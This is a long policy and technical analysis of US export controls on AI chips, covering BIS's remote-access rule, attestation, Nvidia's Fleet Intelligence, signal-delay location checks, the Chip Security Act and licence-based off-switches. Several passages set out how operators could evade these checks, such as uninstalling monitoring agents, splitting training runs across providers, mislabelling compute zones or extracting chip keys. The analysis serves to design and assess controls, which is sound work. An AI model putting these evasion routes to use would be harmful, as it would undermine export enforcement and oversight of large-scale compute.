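The rule of November 2026 mostly avoids the need to classify customers' work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the rule's aim as making it harder for companies from countries of concern to use US chips to train advanced models. But the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use and, with one exception, not on what the customer uses them for.

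The rule responds to a gap in BIS's export controls. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations didn't cover rented computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 the agency prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, but didn't say whether that included renting. After that, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent them, and data centres went up in neighbouring countries to serve those companies.

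#### Whose computing counts

The restricted group consists of Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, with Hong Kong counted as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies headquartered in those places and also companies that people there own or control. This broader reading would matter for a Singaporean company owned by a Chinese individual, with no Chinese parent company. A provider has to ask about ownership and control under either reading, because the rule's customer checks cover both.

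An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because the rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, meaning facilities connected so that they can share resources, balance work between them and replicate data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must also add up computing across separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each is well under the threshold, but together they have a TPP of 12,672,000. A cautious operator would probably combine them, since WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that restricted companies, in the plural, receive.

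Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns operators that the rule can also apply to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that taking part in the training or providing models to such a company is enough. An operator in Malaysia might therefore need to know who its Japanese customer's clients are, which usage records will not show.

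#### What suppliers and operators must know

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day explains. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale, the law presumes that it knew of the forbidden use.

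BIS therefore expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether people from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers, according to National Law Review (2026). Suppliers that sell without a licence must also tell the buyer that switching to the restricted use later will need BIS's permission, because the rule treats that switch as a "transfer" even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same operator. WilmerHale notes that the duty to get permission falls on whoever possesses the hardware, and that data centres run by American companies abroad are not exempt.

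Data centres that already serve restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by that date isn't sufficient. The deadline covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale infers that BIS means the 12 million threshold. That threshold is low by recent standards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice that amount in a low-volume order without a licence.

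#### Exemptions and disputed authority

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. It applies only if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The provider would therefore have to distinguish training a recommender from training another kind of model, which is a harder version of the earlier problem of classifying work. BIS will probably rely on what the customer declares.

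A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of resale there unusually high. Recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports that include the parties, destination, product, TPP and quantity. These reports could help a regulator check an operator's own count of its chips.

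The new licence requirement concerns exports and overseas facilities, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia, for example, uses chips that have never been exported. The disappearance of the earlier executive order matters because the order would have required the provider to identify such a customer.

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to impose all of this. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. BIS now says the 2023 rule already prohibited at least some of these rentals. According to WilmerHale, its argument covers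 cases such as a restricted company using more than half of a data centre's computing, and BIS has invited companies that violated the rule to disclose it.

The power to license chip shipments according to their intended use is well established, so that part of the rule is probably the safest. The requirement on an operator that already has its chips and signs a new customer looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because nothing is shipped. If a court struck it down, BIS could still control new deliveries, but much of its influence over existing data centres would depend on operators wanting to buy more chips.

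### Work for software and work for people

Most of the duties under the rule combine a calculation with a judgement. The table separates the two.

| Duty | What software can do | What needs documents or people |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under 12 million TPP | Add up a customer's chips and refuse a request that would exceed the limit | Decide which sites are linked and which customers to combine |
| Identify restricted companies | Compare names with lists and registers, and repeat the search regularly | Trace the owners and judge whether their papers are genuine |
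| Look into customers' customers | Very little | Write disclosure duties into contracts and question customers |
| Use the recommender exemption | Notice if usage doesn't fit the declared purpose | Obtain the declaration and report to BIS |
| Respond to a change of use | Warn staff when a customer approaches the limit | Apply for a licence or renegotiate the contract |
| Keep evidence | Store logs of chips, dates and accounts | Store ownership papers and explain doubtful decisions |

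Providers can run the calculations on their existing quota systems. A provider could limit every unverified customer to, say, 700 H100s across all linked sites, and raise the quota only after staff had checked the ownership papers. Software would enforce the quota in the meantime, so a delay in the paperwork would restrict the customer's capacity instead of letting the customer exceed the limit. However, a restricted company that opened three accounts under different names could still hold 2,100 chips until somebody linked the accounts, and several restricted customers together could pass the threshold if the rule requires the operator to combine their chips.

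A customer's ownership can also change after the checks are complete. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean customer that rents 1,000 H100s, the number of chips stays the same and no new request reaches the control plane. The operator may learn of the sale only if its contract requires the customer to report it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need, so some will have to renegotiate them before software can apply the limit correctly.

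### Splitting work between providers

A customer can also get round a limit by using two providers. A restricted company that rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated firms has 1,000 in total, but each firm counts only 500 and has no reason to refuse. The rule on linked data centres may not cover this case, because it concerns facilities that operate together and these two share only a customer. That is less certain if the customer connects the facilities itself and runs one job across both.

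Running one job across distant data centres is difficult because chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and the links between sites are slower than those inside a building. Splitting a training run over time is much easier. A developer could train for three months with one provider, copy the latest checkpoint to another and continue there. Copying a ten-terabyte checkpoint at ten gigabits per second takes a little over two hours. Each provider would meter half of the operations, and neither would record a run above the permitted size. The training permit is therefore more vulnerable to splitting than the customer limit.

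One response would be for every provider to report customers above some lower level, perhaps 100 H100s, to a regulator that adds up the reports. This works only if the providers identify the company behind each account in the same way, so it depends on good know-your-customer checks. The regulator would also hold a detailed picture of which companies were building large models, and customers would worry about leaks. The executive order's reporting duty was a version of this scheme confined to foreign customers and highly capable models.

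A permit could instead require the developer to declare its total compute use across all providers, including any earlier training that produced the checkpoint it starts from. Providers would refuse to start a large job without a permit number, and inspectors could compare the declaration with providers' bills. A company with offices and assets in the regulator's country would have a lot to lose from a false declaration, but a shell company set up for a single training run would have very little.

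Neither reply applies to a provider in a country that doesn't take part. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential, because AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. They also think strict checks might make foreign governments and other customers less willing to use American providers. For now, the United States has chosen to pressure other countries rather than seek agreement with them. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Some governments are collecting their own figures, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could reveal that an operator has far more chips than its customer records account for, but not who is using the extra ones.

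A developer could also build its own data centre instead of renting compute. Heim and colleagues would count such a company as a compute provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But the company would then be policing itself.

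## Software checks backed by keys in the chip: attestation and location

A company that runs its own data centre can falsify its logs, so outsiders have little reason to believe them. A secret key inside each chip can make some of those records credible. The operator still controls the machines and runs the checking software, but the chip signs part of the software's report with a key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read or copy. A customer, the chip's maker or a government can then verify the signature from another country. Engineers call this remote attestation. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain such keys, so remote attestation doesn't require designing new chips.

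### From secure boot to a verdict

When the chip powers up, it first runs a small program fixed in the silicon at manufacture. This program and the keys it relies on form the root of trust, on which every later check depends. The program reads the first piece of firmware and verifies the maker's signature on it. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. This is called secure boot, and Intel's Management Engine rejects altered firmware on the same principle.

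Secure boot confirms who signed the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. Unless the chip keeps a counter that blocks downgrades, an operator could reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw. Anyone checking the chip remotely therefore needs to know exactly which firmware version is running.

To provide this information, the device measures its firmware and important settings by computing a hash of each, which is a short number that serves as a digital fingerprint. Many devices combine the hashes into one running value, M, as they start:

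new M = hash of (old M, hash of the next component)

The device measures each component before running it. A malicious component can add to M afterwards, but it can't find an input that returns M to the value expected of a clean machine.

The chip then signs the measurements with its private key. The maker has issued a certificate for the matching public key, so a verifier can tell that the signature came from a genuine chip, and which one. At the start, the verifier sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed report. Without it, an operator could change the firmware and resend an old report.

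Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with their expected values. Nvidia produces a list of these values, called a Reference Integrity Manifest, with each build of the firmware that starts its cards. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that software on the server sends the chip's signed evidence to the company's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with the manifest and returns a pass or a fail.

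A pass means that, at the time of the check, a genuine Nvidia chip was running firmware that Nvidia recognises. It doesn't reveal who was renting the chip, what program was running or which country the chip was in. The result depends heavily on Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the expected values and runs the comparison that decides whether the chip passes. A government could run the comparison on its own servers, but would still need Nvidia's certificates and expected values.

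### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, and the cloud provider's staff could in principle read it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The server's main processor keeps the memory of the customer's virtual machine encrypted, so the hypervisor can manage the machine without reading its contents. The AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two processors encrypt the traffic between them.

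Attestation lets the customer confirm that these protections are on. For example, a developer that wants to run a valuable model at a neocloud it doesn't fully trust can upload the model in encrypted form and keep the key on its own server. When the virtual machine starts, the developer's server requests signed reports from the main processor and the AI chip. If the measurements in the reports match the expected values, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. Otherwise it withholds the key, and the neocloud can't use the model. In this way, the developer uses software to enforce a rule remotely on someone else's hardware.

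A regulator could try something similar for the training permit. It might approve a training program with a fixed maximum number of steps, and require the developer to encrypt its checkpoints with a key that the regulator's server releases only to that program. After a crash or a planned pause, the run could resume only if the program passed attestation again. But the developer already has the data and the program, so it could turn off confidential computing and train with an altered version that doesn't use the regulator's key. The scheme would work only if someone else, such as the cloud provider, refused to run large jobs without attestation.

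Withholding a key is also a slow way to carry out a stop order, because once the key is in the machine's memory, the job can continue until the next restart. The approved program could instead require a new key every few hours and stop if none arrived. Removing that requirement would change the program's measurement, so the altered version would fail attestation.

### Withholding something after a failed check

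The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes detecting violations from responding to them. Its *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. Attestation fits this definition. It becomes enforcement only when someone responds to a failed check by withholding something the operator needs.

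| What to withhold | Who can withhold it | Effect on the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | The owner of an encrypted model or dataset | It can't use the files | A developer already has the keys to its own files |
| Jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler | Chips that fail the check get no work | The operator usually runs the scheduler |
| Updates | The chip's maker | It misses repairs and support for new programs | Old software may keep working for years |
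| Supply | The chip's maker or an exporting government | It can't buy more chips | The chips it already has keep running |

Nvidia and the US government have mostly relied on control over chip supply. BIS's withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule included an authorisation for overseas buyers called National Validated End User status. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips hadn't left the intended country, and BIS explicitly mentioned location checks based on signal delay. The paper argues for giving more access to allied and neutral markets to chip makers whose products have such security features.

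Losing future supply would hurt a cloud company that plans to expand, but many smugglers don't need a second delivery. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, who says that the shell companies involved in resale disappear afterwards. By the time a check failed, there might be no customer left to punish, though investigators could still use the failed check to identify which shipment to trace.

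### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia turned Fleet Intelligence from an optional monitoring tool into a condition of doing business in less than a year. It announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves to monitor power use, temperature and errors. It also said that its AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), had no hardware tracking technology.

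Nvidia was also developing a way to locate its chips at the same time. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated a location feature, which it would offer as an optional software update. An Nvidia official said the feature would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

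Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026. It introduced the enrolment condition for prospective partners in South-East Asia in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia hadn't yet clarified whether existing partners would also have to enrol or whether the condition would spread to other regions. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the condition to all foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's assessment that this was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

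The new condition seems to influence firms that want more chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that another layer of compliance would slow business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approval.

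#### What the agent can and cannot do

The operator installs a small program called an agent on each server that contains AI chips. The agent registers with Nvidia's cloud service, and the server appears on a dashboard within about five minutes. The agent then sends readings such as temperature, power use and how busy each chip is. It is read-only, so it can't slow a chip down or stop it. Nvidia has published the source code so that operators can check what the agent collects.

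These features reassure honest customers but also help dishonest ones. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, part of the tool's documentation, gives a one-line command for removing the agent. An operator could also use the public code to write an agent that sends false temperatures. Forging the integrity report would be much harder, because the chip signs its measurements. The operator's easiest option is to leave the agent off some servers. Signatures can stop an operator from reporting chips that don't exist, but an operator hiding a breach of the customer limit would want to report too few chips. An auditor would have to compare the dashboard with Nvidia's sales records to find the missing chips.

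Only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation in Fleet Intelligence. The tool also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without a signed integrity report. This seems to be a limit of the product more than of the chip, since Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence also requires confidential-computing mode to be off, so a neocloud that turned on that mode for a customer who wanted privacy would lose this integrity check.

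The tool's location labels are weaker still. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that customers can group machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country. A new machine is unassigned until the customer puts it in a zone. An operator that moved its servers to China could leave them in the zone called Malaysia. The guide doesn't mention signal delay, so it is unclear whether Nvidia will meet the new requirement with the location feature that its official described in 2025.

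Nvidia has disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained how BIS's audits will verify location. Customers also choose how long the service keeps their data, which could hamper an audit. The default is 365 days, but an operator with something to hide might choose a shorter period. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and these visits could catch an operator that had simply mislabelled its machines.

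The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, probably a small share of those in use. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesman as saying that "tens of millions" of GPUs are in service in approved countries. He may have been counting more than data-centre chips, but if he meant 20 million of those, the tool would cover about 0.5% of them. The 100,000 also include an unknown number of Hopper chips, for which there is no attestation.

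The same article reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 Nvidia B300 chips on China Telecom's network, although the chips are restricted and should not be in China. Lava identified them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia server-monitoring tool that can sometimes be accessed from outside a data centre without a password. Fleet Intelligence uses related Nvidia software to collect its readings. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

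### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a chip in a data centre. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, GPS signals often can't get through the walls, and an operator could fake them. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took. Since the signal had to travel both ways, the chip can't be farther away than

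maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, and an operator could use a radio link for part of the route, so a cautious regulator would use the larger distances in the last column.

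| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because the island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away and the mainland is farther. The reply wouldn't prove that the chip was in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within range. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap, which can be much smaller than any one circle.

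The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in about a millisecond. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond of signing adds at least 100 km to the estimate. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who found a way to make the chip sign faster could then use the time saved to hide some of the distance.

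#### Why extra delay does not help a smuggler

An operator can easily delay a chip's reply, for example by holding the message before passing it on, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer, the operator would have to send the signal faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, could not reply within 10 milliseconds over any network, because the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds through fibre and about 17 at the speed of light.

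A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because a busy network or an indirect route can also cause delay. The verifier should repeat the test and use the fastest result, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is within range. For the same reason, the location rule should require operators to show that their chips are within range, rather than penalise every slow reply, which would punish some operators for having a poor connection.

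The landmarks have to be close to the data centres. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not have to build its own network. These costs are small compared with the value of the chips. One investigation found that about $1 billion worth had reached China in three months.

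#### What the method assumes about the key

The test locates the private key, which is the same as locating the chip only if the key can't leave it. An operator might move a chip to China and leave a small computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. If that computer has to forward each message to the chip for signing, the round trip to China makes the reply too late to pass the test. But if the computer has a copy of the key, it can sign the message itself and pass.

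Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could potentially extract a chip's key. Extracting the keys from a large shipment would be laborious if each chip has its own, unless the attacker found a flaw that exposed many at once. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but telling a few chips apart is much easier than picking one out of 100,000.

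Many smugglers may not need to extract a chip's keys, because they can put the chips on a private network that no landmark server can reach. The regulator then gets no reply, but it would also get none from chips that were broken, in storage or temporarily without power. So the rule must specify what happens when a chip doesn't reply. It could, for instance, give the last known owner 30 days to restore the connection or show the chip to an inspector.

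#### Adding inspections

Inspectors and signal checks can each catch tricks that the other would miss. Earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme involved false paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real machines were shipped onward after inspections. A dummy shell may fool an inspector counting boxes, but it would fail a signal check because it has no key to sign a reply. A small computer with a stolen key could pass the signal check, but an inspector who asked to see the GPU would find it missing.

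Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, came to a similar conclusion in September 2026 after investigating what location checks can and can't do for export controls. According to the summaries on CSET's *export controls* page, the two best methods are signal checks, which CSET calls "ping-based location verification", and physical inspections. A cost-benefit analysis found signal checks more cost-effective. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

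Even a few random visits might deter an operator from trying to extract keys, because the operator wouldn't know which chips inspectors would ask to see. Neither visits nor signal checks would show whether a company in China was renting the chips remotely.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the bill also directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further security mechanisms and decide whether to require them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the bill covered chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, and that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion,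 tampering or unauthorised use.

The wording became looser as the bill progressed. The original version required the Commerce Department to have chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House amendment from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) allowed a year and required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism that "permits location verification". Such a mechanism could plausibly be separate from the chip.

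Supporters of the bill read it broadly too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that chip makers could use software, firmware or hardware to comply, and potentially on-site inspections. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, adds sworn statements from companies, and reports that a signal from the chip would be the hardest option to evade. If a sworn statement is enough, an exporter could comply without any technical check, and the government would rely on the same paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

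The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

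Eastland describes the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. If the final text offers that choice, the current version of Fleet Intelligence might satisfy it, even where the customer supplies the location. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether to accept an inventory that the operator compiles itself. Requiring signed replies to independent landmarks would be much stricter, and the Act seems to allow either approach.

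#### Objections and Nvidia's private position

The chip industry has opposed the bill mainly over cost and feasibility. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, and other trade bodies called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association wrote that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unfeasible.

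Part of the disagreement is over whether chip makers would have to redesign their products. A redesign would make a 180-day deadline unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months. The deadline therefore looks feasible for recent chips that need only new firmware, but much less feasible for designs that lack a suitable key.

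According to Infobae's account of Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, he said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that of course the company could verify chips' locations. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His account is weak evidence by itself, since he co-sponsors the bill and nobody has confirmed what he said. Nvidia's actions are better evidence. It requires foreign neoclouds to use its software to verify the location of their chips, so it can't easily maintain that location checks are unfeasible. It could still argue that nobody has tested them against a determined smuggler.

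Critics also doubt that the checks would catch the right people. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest American companies would pay for unproven systems and report false alarms, while smuggling networks would keep hiding the real buyers. It recommends that Congress focus instead on who is acquiring chips. Nvidia also worries that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips may buy from a competitor such as Huawei.

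The checks could be useful even though a slow or missing reply proves little and false alarms are a serious concern. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure system would give BIS an early sign of suspicious activity and help it act faster. BIS has very few people to follow chips through several countries, and a list of, say, 500 chips that had stopped replying would give them somewhere to start. The list would have to be short, though. If thousands of chips dropped off the network every week for innocent reasons, it would not help the inspectors.

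The Act would not give the government a way to shut down a chip that turned up in the wrong country. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence. The government would have to seize the chip, prosecute the seller or refuse further exports. Foster wants to go further, and plans in 2027 to propose a law requiring advanced processors to verify their operating licences before they could connect.

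## Controls built into the chip

A chip that fails a location check keeps running until a person intervenes. Several research groups have proposed controls that would automatically stop or slow a chip that has no permission to run. These controls would be in the silicon, the firmware or a sealed box around the chip, so they would stay in place if the owner sold the chip or shipped it abroad.

Most of these designs give the chip permission that expires, because an order to stop might never reach it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. If the chip instead counts down a limited allowance, an owner who cuts the connection can no longer renew it.

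### One licence from issue to expiry

Researchers call the simplest design offline licensing. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and Aarne and colleagues at CNAS described it in 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) works out a version that would run in firmware.

Suppose an operator applies for a 30-day licence for one H100 chip. If the regulator approves, its licence server writes a message that identifies the chip and states an allowance, then signs the message with a private key. The operator can load the signed message over a network or from a memory stick. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so it can check the signature without contacting the regulator.

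The firmware design measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because every AI chip can already count them. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second, 30 days is about 4.4 quadrillion cycles. When the chip starts, the firmware looks in permanent memory for a valid licence that it hasn't used before. It rejects unreasonable allowances, such as negative numbers. It then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down while the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the firmware looks for another licence, and the chip stops if there isn't one.

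In the RAND version, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip instead slows to 1% of its normal performance. A job with a month left would then take more than eight years, so the effect on a training run is nearly the same. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features after purchase. Intel has therefore already sold chips with features that work only with its permission, although its customers agreed to this and had little reason to attack the lock.

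The operator can store several licences in advance so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt its work. But an operator with three unused monthly licences could train for another three months after the regulator stopped issuing them, so the regulator has to limit how many licences an operator can store if it wants to be able to stop a run quickly.

Clock cycles set a ceiling on a chip's work, but they are a crude measure of it, since a chip can use them up while doing very little. In 30 days at full speed, an H100 can perform about 5.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations on 8-bit numbers, so a developer would need about 19,500 monthly licences to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cloud provider can already calculate this ceiling from a customer's bills. The regulator could use licence records to calculate it for developers that own their data centres and so have no cloud bills.

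### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill would require operating licences, an idea he had discussed in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). The licence he described had an expiry date. Before each start, the chip would compare that date with a trusted timer, and it would not start if the licence had expired. Owners might renew the licence every six months. Foster said that Nvidia's modules already contain a suitable timer.

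If a chip checks its licence only at start-up, one that started the day before its licence expired could keep running until its next restart, possibly long enough to finish a training run. The firmware design described above avoids this because its meter counts down during use. Foster's version could avoid it by checking the timer every hour.

The licence also depends on secure boot, the check that rejects firmware without the maker's signature. Foster said that Nvidia's public documents were ambiguous about a debug mode that appeared to bypass this check, and that exported chips must not have such a mode. The chips would also need protection against being downgraded to firmware that predates the licence requirement.

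Foster is interested in licences for more than preventing smuggling. He expects governments to require owners of large clusters to report what they are doing, and officials could insist on these reports each time an owner applied to renew its licence. He would split the signing key among about six countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence together and no single government could grant or block one.

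The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is much more cautious. He said in the talk that the bill called for studying time-limited licensing, not requiring it. According to CSIS, the draft also prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. Automatic expiry is hard to reconcile with that prohibition, because the chip would stop before anyone had heard the owner's case. Foster's new bill would probably have to specify what warning owners get and how they can appeal before the licence runs out.

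### Thousands of small off-switches

A firmware licence relies on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole check. Petrie therefore proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each new chip. Each block would check its own licence and control a simple but essential piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address.

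When the power comes on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip passes through its owner to whoever has the authority to approve use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer permanently wired into the circuit, then increases its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become faulty.

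Operators couldn't stockpile these licences as the firmware design allows, because each must match a number that the block has just generated. That makes a stop order more dependable, but a power cut would erase every allowance in the building, and no chip could resume until new licences arrived. In case the network fails, Petrie suggests using satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup and making licences valid for several days, though the longer validity wouldn't help a chip that had lost power.

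The volume of licences seems manageable. If a data centre had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, one renewal would take 100 million signatures. At about 64 bytes each, the signatures would total 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

The blocks would also take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate, this comes to 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for protection against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block needed five times as many, the blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, so space alone is unlikely to rule the design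 out.

Honest owners might worry more about blocks that fail by accident. If one block in a million broke each year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop a fault annually. A manufacturer would have to make the chip tolerate a few broken blocks without making the damage easy for an attacker to imitate.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie's blocks would check whether a chip has permission to run, but not what it is running. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) set out the engineering options.

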